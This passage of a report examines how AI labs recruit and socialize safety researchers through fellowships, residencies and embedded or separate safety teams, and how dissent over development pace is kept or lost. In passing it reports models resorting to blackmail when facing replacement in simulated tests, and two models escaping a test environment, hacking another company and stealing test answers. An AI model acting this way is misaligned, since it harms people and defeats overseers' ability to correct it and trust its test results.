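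Many fellows then join the company. Anthropic said in January 2026 that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, and most recently that over 35 percent have joined. The two figures are compatible, since people can turn down an offer and the program grew between the two reports. If the second figure applies to all 200 fellows, about 70 have joined.

OpenAI started a similar pilot for external researchers in September 2026, which runs until February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The fellows have OpenAI mentors and a cohort of peers, and can work in Berkeley or remotely. They get a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. By the end they have to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI didn't announce how many fellows it would take or who would choose their projects, and it is too early to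 know how many it will hire. Neither company said in its announcements whether it can hold back a fellow's paper.

Both companies' fellows can work at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that has more than 300 visitors a week. Constellation also runs its own five-month program there, the Astra Fellowship. Over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at the labs, nonprofits and government institutes.

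MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with mentors from all three labs and other organizations, runs the largest of these programs. In early 2026 it was taking more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors per cohort. The main phase usually lasts 12 weeks, and MATS (2026) says fellows typically work out their project with their mentor in the early weeks. Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and about 75 percent of them continue for another 6 to 12 months.

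According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which also gives the terms for autumn 2026, mentors should spend at least an hour a week with each fellow. MATS's research managers also help, so a fellow with a mentor at a lab has another adviser who doesn't work there. MATS says 75 percent of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which includes jobs outside the labs.

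About ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team supervised roughly 50 outside researchers in a year. In early 2025, Google DeepMind counted about 25 papers from that work. In one London group that MATS advertises, fellows choose from a list of projects that the team's researchers suggest.

Individual mentors have a large say in who gets in. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) describes getting full marks on MATS's coding test but no offer, while knowing people who got in with 480 out of 600. One mentor to whom yeedrag had not applied sent a further test anyway. For Astra, yeedrag completed a five-hour research exercise and a half-hour interview with one Google DeepMind researcher, then received an offer from another. Mentors can therefore pick people who already agree with them.

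### Temporary jobs and permanent ones

The OpenAI Residency lasts six months. OpenAI introduced it in 2022 to replace two more curriculum-based programs, and hired residents as salaried employees to work on its teams' active projects. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) describes it as a way into AI from fields such as physics and neuroscience. *Call for Applications* (Ogar, 2025) confirms that 2026 residents also join as full-time employees, with senior researchers as mentors. OpenAI says only that it may consider some of them for permanent jobs, depending on their performance and its business needs.

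The residency covers research in general and not safety in particular, so only some residents, if any, are safety hires with embedded onboarding.

Students in Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* work directly with a host team for 12 to 24 weeks and must spend at least four days a week in a Google office. One application covers all of Google's AI teams, so a student who hopes to study safety may end up doing something else.

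Permanent jobs on Google DeepMind's safety team take longer to get, usually at least a couple of months. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026), two senior members of the team, ask applicants for a paragraph on why they would fit and another on why they want the job. Applicants then have a short screening interview, about four more interviews, and meetings to match them with a team. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) also requires three years of experience, so these newcomers will bring habits from earlier jobs.

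Farquhar and Shah look for people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and that "we have a responsibility to do something about it". These sound like pivotal assumptions in Schein's sense. Ruth could accept all of them and still think the labs should slow down. The team also says its members disagree about the best plan, and that anyone can raise an objection and get a hearing.

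The team sees its job mainly as producing evidence and techniques, and less as advocacy, though it grants that advocacy is important in some circumstances. Farquhar and Shah say they described this approach mainly to attract candidates who are enthusiastic about it. A researcher who wanted to spend much of her time arguing for slower releases might not apply, in which case the team's onboarding would not explain her absence.

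In 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote that members could generally choose their projects if they convinced him the work would help and found enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but said the number was made up. Staff working on the company's safety framework had less choice. On Nicholson's theory, this much discretion should make it easier for newcomers to change their roles, though they would have to persuade Shah first.

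Senior researchers can join on better terms. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved to Anthropic in 2025, expected the company to let him work on the safety problems he cared about. In *Career Update*, he also reasons that if everything was terrible he could "just leave after two months". A less established researcher might find that harder. Carlsmith wrote a post about his views on Anthropic before starting there, which would help him notice later if they had changed. He shared it with the company's communications staff before publishing it, though.

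Some safety jobs rarely go to outsiders. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that labs rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products. These engineers are already used to the company, and much of their socialization may have happened years before they took on safety work.

### How the routes score

The table rates six routes on Van Maanen and Schein's six pairs. D means a published description documents the rating, I means the rating is an inference, and U means the rating is unknown.

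| Pair | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI Residency | Google student researcher | MATS | Google DeepMind safety team, direct hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Both (D) | Both (D) | Both (I) | Individual (I) | Both (D) | Individual (I) |
| Formal or informal | Both (D) | Both (D) | Informal (D) | Informal (I) | Both (D) | U |
| Sequential or random | Sequential (D) | U | U | U | Sequential (D) | U |
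| Fixed or variable | Fixed (D) | Fixed (D) | Fixed (D) | Fixed (D) | Fixed (D) | U |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial (D) | Serial (I) | Depends on team (I) | Depends on team (I) | Serial (D) | Serial (I) |
| Investiture or divestiture | U | U | U | U | U | Investiture (I) |

Fellows get "both" in the first row because they belong to a cohort but have their own projects and mentors. They get "both" in the second row because they work apart from regular staff but learn mostly by doing research. MATS also holds seminars two or three times a week. The timetable row covers only how long the post lasts, and "sequential" refers only to the steps within the program.

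Nearly every entry in the last row is unknown because an advertisement can't show how colleagues treat a newcomer's identity. The one inferred entry is based on selection, because a team that picks people who already like its approach has little reason to change them.

"Serial" onboarding can also differ depending on how much experience the mentor has at the lab. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, reports that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so that the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there, which left him in "the top 30% by tenure". At least two-thirds of the staff were therefore new. A newcomer's mentor might have arrived only a few months earlier, as at Epstein's computer firm, and have few settled habits to pass on. Google DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016, so a mentor there could have a decade of precedent to draw on. However, the OpenAI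 figures cover the whole company, and its safety staff may have been there longer.

### What the mixture predicts

None of the fellowships is clearly institutionalized or individualized. We can roughly place the Anthropic program on Jones's scale by scoring each structured tactic 1, each unstructured one −1 and each mixture 0. The known steps, fixed length and experienced mentors score 1 each, and the two mixtures score 0. The average across all six tactics ranges from .33 if colleagues strip away the fellow's identity to .67 if they affirm it (investiture, which Jones counts as structured).

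The program is moderately institutionalized, so Jones would predict moderately custodial fellows. It also uses the two tactics most closely linked to acceptance in his sample, serial guidance and a fixed timetable. A few more one-to-one meetings wouldn't change this prediction much if the mentor is an experienced safety researcher.

Van Maanen and Schein's combinations of tactics don't fit fellowships well either. A fellow belongs to a group, is partly separated from regular staff and has a fixed timetable, as in their combination for content innovation. But a fellow also follows set steps and has a predecessor to copy, as in the custodial combination.

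The two theories disagree most directly about the timetable. A fellow knows when the program ends, but if she wants a job at the lab, the step she cares about is the offer, and she may not know when or whether it will come. If the end date counts as her timetable, it is fixed, so Van Maanen and Schein would expect more innovation and Jones less. If the offer counts, the timetable is variable and the predictions are reversed.

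Both theories may also fit fellowships poorly. Fellows have to produce new research, so nearly every successful one would score as innovative on a questionnaire about methods. The mentors and the company settle much of the work's purpose earlier, when they decide which projects to pitch. Anthropic's fellows have published some unflattering results, including from tests of 16 leading models in simulated companies, where models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful behavior when they faced replacement. This work is valuable, but the program exists to produce it, so it gives little indication of whether the same fellows would tell the company to slow down.

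### A long trial for both sides

Labs have good reasons to try people out before hiring them. The managers MATS interviewed had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so a bad hire used up supervision they were short of. They relied most on having worked with a candidate directly or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, and a fellowship provides both.

A fellowship also gives a fellow reasons to please her mentor. Anthropic first asked for people who were excited to do safety research full time after the fellowship, and by January 2026 it was also asking for interest in a full-time job at Anthropic. A fellow's chance of an offer is around 40 percent, which is high enough to be worth protecting. The mentor may suggest the project, judge the result and recommend her to other employers, so annoying him could hurt her chances at more than one job. At MATS, the mentor's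 endorsement also affects whether she gets an extension. These incentives could influence her even if she never hides her opinions. For example, she might choose the project her mentor seems most keen on and never get around to discussing the release schedule.

However, a fellow who agrees with everything may not impress anyone. Some of the managers complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, and MATS suggests that mentors rate fellows on independence. The managers wanted people who could choose good research directions without constant guidance, so a fellow has more reason to disagree about an experiment than about the company's strategy.

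The end date gives Ruth some protection. If she dislikes what she sees after four months, she can leave with a paper and a recommendation, and nobody will ask why she quit. She will have met people from other organizations, and most Anthropic fellows haven't joined the company afterward. One rejection needn't end a career either, since yeedrag got into Astra after MATS rejected their application, so the system is closer to what Van Maanen calls a contest than a tournament.

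By the end of the fellowship, she could judge whether her mentor was honest and whether the safety staff did good work. But as a fellow outside the company, without access to its internal systems, she would have little chance to see what she most needs to know, which is what managers do with a worrying test result. A resident on a research team might find out, but would be an employee surrounded by the company's own staff for six months. A residency could therefore teach her more about the lab, but it would also give the lab more opportunity to change her mind.

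A trial can also filter people by their views without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 of 200 fellows think the lab moves too fast, and 25 of them end up joining it, compared with 45 of the other 100. That makes 70 hires, or 35 percent of the fellows, the same share as at Anthropic. Critics would make up half of the fellows but only 36 percent of the hires. The totals would be the same whether critics turned down offers or didn't receive them.

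To tell whether fellows are being cautious or have been persuaded, researchers could ask them in confidence what they think of the lab's pace when they arrive, just before they learn about an offer, and a few months later. They could then compare these answers with what the fellows told their mentors. If a fellow had only been cautious, her private opinion would stay the same, and she might voice it openly after the decision. If her mentor had persuaded her, her private answers would change too.

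## Placing safety researchers in model-building teams or in a separate group

A lab that hires Ruth permanently has to decide whether to put her on the team that trains its models, where the engineers would teach her the job, or in a separate group of safety researchers with its own head. OpenAI's leaders have argued for tying safety work more closely to model building. Some former employees and outside observers worry about what the company loses by doing so.

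A lab can decide separately whom Ruth works beside and whom she reports to. The members of a safety group can sit together and teach one another even if the group reports to a research executive. A safety researcher can also sit with the engineers but have a manager in the safety group. Embedded onboarding depends on whom she works beside, while news about reorganizations is mostly about who manages whom. A merger on the organization chart therefore doesn't show that newcomers now learn the job from model builders.

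### The case for the training team

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for integration in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under a research executive. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also told *Wired* that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

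Suppose a fault takes four weeks to fix. If a separate safety group gets the finished model two weeks before release, the company can only delay the release or release the model with the fault. If a safety researcher on the training team finds the fault in an unfinished version ten weeks before release, the engineers can fix it and keep the date, so she doesn't have to persuade anyone to delay.

She would also know more about the model. An engineer might mention at lunch that some of her test questions had got into the training data, which would explain a suspiciously good score. A group that saw only the finished model might never find out. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* makes a related argument for doing safety research at a frontier lab, since some problems may appear only in the most capable models. But any researcher with access to those models gets that benefit, whichever team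 she is on.

These advantages would help Ruth make a model safer on the existing schedule. Chen cited the faster pace as a reason to reorganize, but Ruth thinks the pace itself is the problem. She could be very useful to the training team for years without ever raising that concern.

### The case for a separate group

A separate group can consider all of a model's risks together. Constantin (2026) made this point in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given biological and cyber risks to different leaders. Constantin wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that "no single team now holds the whole picture."

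An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why it could matter where safety researchers sit. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, got onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. A cyber specialist might see this mainly as evidence of dangerous hacking skills, while a researcher who studies whether models do what people intend might see it mainly as cheating. The two together are worse than either alone, so someone has to be in a position to notice both.

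A separate group can also reward researchers for different things. If the head of the training team decides on Ruth's raise, Ruth has little to gain by delaying that team's model. A head of safety might promote her for the delay if she had good reasons for it.

But having its own head doesn't give a group much power if the company's leaders can ignore it or break it up.

### OpenAI's reorganizations

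In July 2023, OpenAI formed a separate safety group, the Superalignment team, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into wider research efforts.

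Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained by August 2024. He said the company was increasingly marginalizing people who focused on the subject.

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left in October 2024, and moved the team's staff elsewhere. In early 2026 it did the same with Mission Alignment, a team of seven that promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

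The July 2026 merger put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. However, Glaese was already head of alignment, so the safety teams' new boss came from within the field.

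In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the change as a "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

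OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget then corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's response.

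In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. If they do, Jain may have the whole picture that Constantin thought was missing, though in July Jain was reporting to an executive who also ran research. The arrangement wasn't entirely new, since a spokesperson had said in 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

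None of this shows who teaches a new safety researcher at OpenAI. The upheaval may affect newcomers more than the reporting lines do. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several safety leaders who left that summer, and cites a *Wired* report that the teams overseeing alignment for the strongest models were going through a messy reorganization. A researcher who arrived then might have had few experienced colleagues to copy and no clear path ahead. Van Maanen and Schein would expect this to encourage innovation, but it could also have left her unsure whom to warn about a bad test result.

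### Groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has several safety groups with their own leads. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science, announced a team in January 2024 to look for ways the company's own alignment methods could fail. *Core Views on AI Safety* had already compared this kind of work to that of a red team, which attacks what a blue team builds. A newcomer to Hubinger's team would be expected to criticize Anthropic's alignment methods, but not necessarily to question whether the company should build its next model.

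Some of Google DeepMind's safety groups work more directly on its products than others. In a 2024 summary of their work, members of its AGI safety team said the team was part of a larger safety organization under Anca Dragan. That organization also included Gemini Safety, which worked on safety training for the company's current models. Ruth would have safety researchers around her in either group, but in Gemini Safety she would probably work more closely with the people who build and release models.

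Both companies therefore combine separate groups with close contact, an arrangement that researchers who built on March's work found useful in simulations. The companies' descriptions cover what teams do but give little idea of what a newcomer hears from colleagues in her first months.

### Four steps from a desk to silence

The claim that embedded onboarding weakens challenge to strategy depends on four premises:

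1. Safety hires on training teams learn the job mostly from people who build models.
2. Those people accept the company's strategy.
3. The newcomers come to accept it too.
4. They end up challenging it less than they would have in a separate group.

Someone who gives each premise a 75 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 32 percent chance. Embedding could still weaken dissent in another way, such as by leaving Ruth too busy to think about strategy.

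Safety researchers who start in model-building teams are, by definition, taught by model builders, so the argument's premise about who teaches newcomers holds for them. But nobody seems to have published how many safety hires start this way. If most join separate safety groups instead, the argument could be right about embedded researchers and still explain little about the labs.

### Do the people who build models accept the strategy?

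Many employees of AI companies are worried about the pace of AI development. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and more than 1,300 by September.

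The letter is weaker evidence of dissent than it appears from those numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and both companies officially endorsed it. A new employee who signed at either company was agreeing with its leaders. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg criticized the "doom" in rival labs' discourse on the day the letter came out. Even there, though, the chief scientist had signed.

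The signers also didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprints a passage in which the signers wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An employee could sign and still want her own company to keep going at full speed until everyone agrees to stop.

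Several lab leaders soon went further. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios later reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. This makes "accepting the strategy" harder to define, because a newcomer who argued for a coordinated slowdown in October was repeating her chief executive's position. She would still have been challenging that position if she had wanted her company to stop training by itself.

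Jacob Coxon did challenge his company, resigning in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Three years among model builders had evidently not made him accept the race. But he is only one person, and researchers who did come to accept it wouldn't have made the news.

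Two of Anthropic's safety leads publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That doesn't fit a simple account in which people worry less the longer they stay, although senior staff may have been more worried to begin with.

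Marks also explained that companies keep building because they are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will get there first. If the engineers around Ruth think this way, they will tell her that she is right about the danger and that this is why careful people have to stay in front. She may find this much harder to resist than reassurance that the models are safe, because she can accept it without giving up any of her fears. After a year she could be as frightened as ever but no longer think the company should slow down if its competitors don't.

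Staff concerns about their own companies' models have also become more specific. After the Hugging Face break-in, a source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

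This is closer to challenging strategy than signing the letter was, because it concerns what these employees' own companies should train and release. It suggests that onboarding hasn't prevented widespread objections after a frightening year. But Axios didn't report how many of the worried employees were newcomers, safety researchers or members of training teams. Both the letter and the Axios report could look the same even if embedded safety hires were half as likely to object as their colleagues in separate groups.

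### Would the newcomer come to agree?

We can't draw a clear answer from Jones's findings. An embedded hire like Ruth starts alone and learns on the job, and both individual and informal onboarding were associated with more innovation in his sample. We can score her onboarding in the same rough way as Anthropic's fellowship, with −1 for each of those tactics and 0 for her unknown steps and timetable. Her average then falls between −.67 and 0, depending on whether she has experienced guides and whether colleagues affirm her identity, compared with .33 to .67 for the fellowship. Jones's theory would therefore predict that Ruth would be less custodial on the training team than as a fellow, the opposite of what critics of embedding fear.

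However, the average gives no extra weight to serial onboarding, the tactic most closely linked to acceptance. Ruth's onboarding is serial only if the engineers count as experienced guides. Van Maanen and Schein would first ask what the engineers believe. Ruth might learn from someone like Coxon to question the company, or from the colleague at the next desk to defend the race.

Journalists offer a comparison from outside business. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military let hundreds of reporters live and travel with its units, a practice it called embedding. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2004) compared newspaper stories by embedded reporters with stories by other reporters. The embedded reporters' stories were more favorable to the military overall and to individual troops, and focused more on particular events and less on the wider context.

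This doesn't necessarily mean that the soldiers had won the reporters over. Andrew Lindner (2009) studied 742 articles by 156 print reporters, some embedded, some stationed in Baghdad and some traveling independently. The embedded reporters wrote mostly about soldiers' experiences, while those in Baghdad wrote more about what the war did to Iraqi civilians. Reporters tend to write about what is in front of them, so an embedded reporter could have kept every doubt about the war and still filed stories that made it look better.

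Embedded reporters could also stick to the facts. The Project for Excellence in Journalism examined 108 embedded television reports from the first days of the war and classed 94 percent as mainly factual. None showed a person being hit by weapons fire, so even factual reports could leave viewers with a very incomplete picture of the war.

Something similar could happen to Ruth. On the training team she would see engineers work until midnight to fix a fault, but she would rarely meet anyone harmed by a model after its release. Her reports could remain accurate but come to cover mostly the faults the team was fixing. She might not notice this shift in her reports, because she wouldn't have changed her mind about anything.

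The comparison isn't exact. The reporters depended on soldiers for their safety and worked under military rules about what they could publish. Ruth would do neither. Editors also chose whom to send, and some may have picked reporters who got along with soldiers. But the reporters had editors elsewhere and usually went home within weeks or months. Ruth's employer runs the training team, and she may stay for years, so the effect on her could be larger.

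### Compared with a separate group

Even if the training team changed Ruth's view of the strategy, a separate group might have changed it too. Its members may have learned that objecting to release dates doesn't change them, or they may have agreed with the strategy when they joined. Showing that embedding was responsible would require comparing Ruth with a similar researcher in that group, and nobody seems to have done this.

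The Superalignment team's history suggests that researchers in a separate group can keep their objections but still leave the company. Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities openly only when he left, and the company then dissolved the team. A lab that wants dissent has to count the objections it loses when people leave as well as those it loses when people change their minds.

Embedded researchers might also object less often but have more effect. Suppose a researcher in a separate group raises ten objections a year, each with a 5 percent chance of changing a decision, while an embedded researcher raises four, each with a 20 percent chance. On average, the embedded researcher would change 0.8 decisions a year and the researcher in the separate group would change 0.5.

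Those chances are invented, and they would probably vary by subject. Ruth's influence with the engineers would help her much less with release dates, which engineers usually can't change. If she were embedded, she might therefore come to focus her objections on faults and tests, where they worked, and question the company's pace less and less.

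## Arrangements meant to protect independent judgment

If a lab puts Ruth on its training team, at least six arrangements might still help keep her from gradually dropping her questions about the pace. Each counters a different way the team could win her over, and each has a drawback.

| Arrangement | What it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A manager outside the team | The team's power over her pay and promotion | Engineers may tell her less |
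| A mentor from another team | Her reliance on the team to explain events | She learns the job more slowly |
| Continued outside contacts | Her dependence on colleagues for advice and company | Confidential information may leak |
| Guaranteed publication | The company's power to hold back unwelcome results | Managers may keep her out of meetings |
| Rotation between teams | Loyalties that build up over years | She loses expertise with each move |
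| A written record of her early views | Changes of mind that she doesn't notice | She may defend old views out of pride |

Labs and legislators have mostly worked on protecting employees who already disagree. An anonymous hotline helps a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous, but not one who has learned from her colleagues that alarming results are normal, because she won't think she has anything to report.

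### Who she answers to and who teaches her

The closest evidence on reporting lines comes from banking. State and federal supervisors take turns examining American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither a bank's preferences nor its financial health determines which one examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision.

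The verdict depended on which agency the examiner worked for, but this isn't evidence that having supervisors take turns made anyone stricter. The agencies may hire and train different people, so we can't attribute the whole difference to whom the examiners answered to. *Inconsistent Regulators* also reports more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision, though those states may differ in other ways.

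If Ruth reported to the head of safety instead of the head of training, she might likewise judge a borderline test result more severely. But the engineers might treat her as an inspector and stop mentioning problems to her at lunch. She would also still learn the job from them, because she would sit beside them all week and might see her manager for only an hour.

When the release date doesn't move, Ruth could ask a mentor from another team, who has no stake in it, whether that is usual. The Dallas police study suggests that the first teacher matters most, so she would need this mentor in her first weeks. But that is also when she most needs to know where her team keeps its test records, which an outsider can't tell her. The lab could have an engineer teach her the tools and the outside mentor discuss what the results mean.

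Nobody seems to have tested whether outside mentors keep newcomers more independent. An outside mentor who gave up objecting years ago could easily make Ruth more accepting of the status quo than the engineers would.

### Rotation and the successor who will check

Bank supervisors also rotate examiners to keep them from getting too close to the banks. Starling Insights describes a 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two of the main bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, moved the case managers responsible for large banks every five years, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no such rule for its case managers. The auditors warned that long assignments could threaten case managers' independence, and described managers who overrode examiners' assessments without consulting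 the examiners.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, measured how rotation affected reporting, though they studied a commercial bank's loan officers rather than examiners. The officers tended to withhold bad news about a borrower if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to hand the borrower to a colleague, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem did less harm to an officer's career than having a successor expose it.

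So the officers became more candid before anyone replaced them, without needing to feel less loyal to their borrowers. Suppose Ruth has approved a test for two years and now suspects that the models recognize it. If another researcher will take over in the spring, she has a good reason to report the problem before her successor finds it. The planned handover would help the lab find faults in her work, but it wouldn't necessarily make her question the release schedule, because a successor can expose a bad test much more easily than a failure to object to the company's strategy.

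A successor may also be more lenient. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that who examined a bank partly predicted its rating, even after accounting for the bank's condition. Rotation spreads these differences out but doesn't raise the average standard. A manager could also use rotation to move an awkward critic elsewhere, unless the lab sets the dates in advance, as the supervisors do.

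The right interval between rotations depends on how long the work takes to learn. If Ruth needed Louis's six to ten months to settle in on each team, she would spend 10 to 17 percent of a five-year posting learning, but 50 to 83 percent of a one-year posting. She would probably learn faster on her second team at the same lab, but a yearly rotation could still leave her permanently short of the knowledge and standing she needs to object well.

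### Real dissenters and appointed ones

A lab could also accept that newcomers will come to agree with it, and assign someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, improves a group's thinking as much as someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered an injury case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were all written by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the victim should get low compensation. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. In some groups this dissenter seemed to believe the argument, and in others the experimenter had asked the dissenter to make it, but the wording was the same in both. The participants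 then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were their own and how many repeated what they had read.

The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by measuring the number and quality of solutions that groups produced. They compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the genuine dissenter did better than groups with any of the three devil's advocates.

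The advocate who agreed with the assigned position is the most relevant to Ruth. The group knew that this person believed the argument, but the assignment still seems to have weakened its effect. If the lab made Ruth its official critic, her colleagues might similarly start to see her real objections as part of her job. Nemeth suggests a reason in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she says "you can't argue with the person who's pretending."

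She also says that one challenger can free others from the majority's influence, even if the challenger is wrong. An engineer who privately doubts a release may speak up after Ruth does, whether or not Ruth's reasons are right. The lab would lose that benefit if Ruth came to agree with it and a colleague were assigned to argue her old objections.

However, the experiments measured how people thought during a short task. They didn't test whether a critic changes a company's plans, or whether people still listen to the same dissenter after a year of weekly meetings.

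Assigned criticism can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. The comparison didn't include a genuine dissenter, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's results. A lab could reasonably assign a critic to check a release plan, as long as it didn't treat the critic as a replacement for people who disagree.

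### Friends, papers and a letter to herself

Ruth can talk through her work with people outside the lab. A former colleague at the university could tell her that a result the engineers consider routine would alarm most researchers. But she can discuss only what the lab allows her to share, and a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed how unclear that limit can be.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization and breaking OpenAI's rules on accessing and handling sensitive information (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). OpenAI later said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision wasn't about raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

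The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent experts, and that now "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

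The public doesn't know exactly what they shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair, but the firings could affect newcomers either way. A researcher who joined OpenAI that month would probably have heard about them from colleagues before reading any policy on outside contacts, and might have decided to avoid outside contacts altogether. A lab that wants its staff to keep such contacts could list the organizations they may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and a person who will answer questions within a day. This would also protect the lab's secrets better than leaving people to guess.

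A continuing university post would give Ruth friends and a second employer outside the lab. She could return to the university if she left the lab, so she would have less to lose by objecting. But she would be away from the lab for part of each week, and managers might be reluctant to show their most sensitive results to someone who also works elsewhere.

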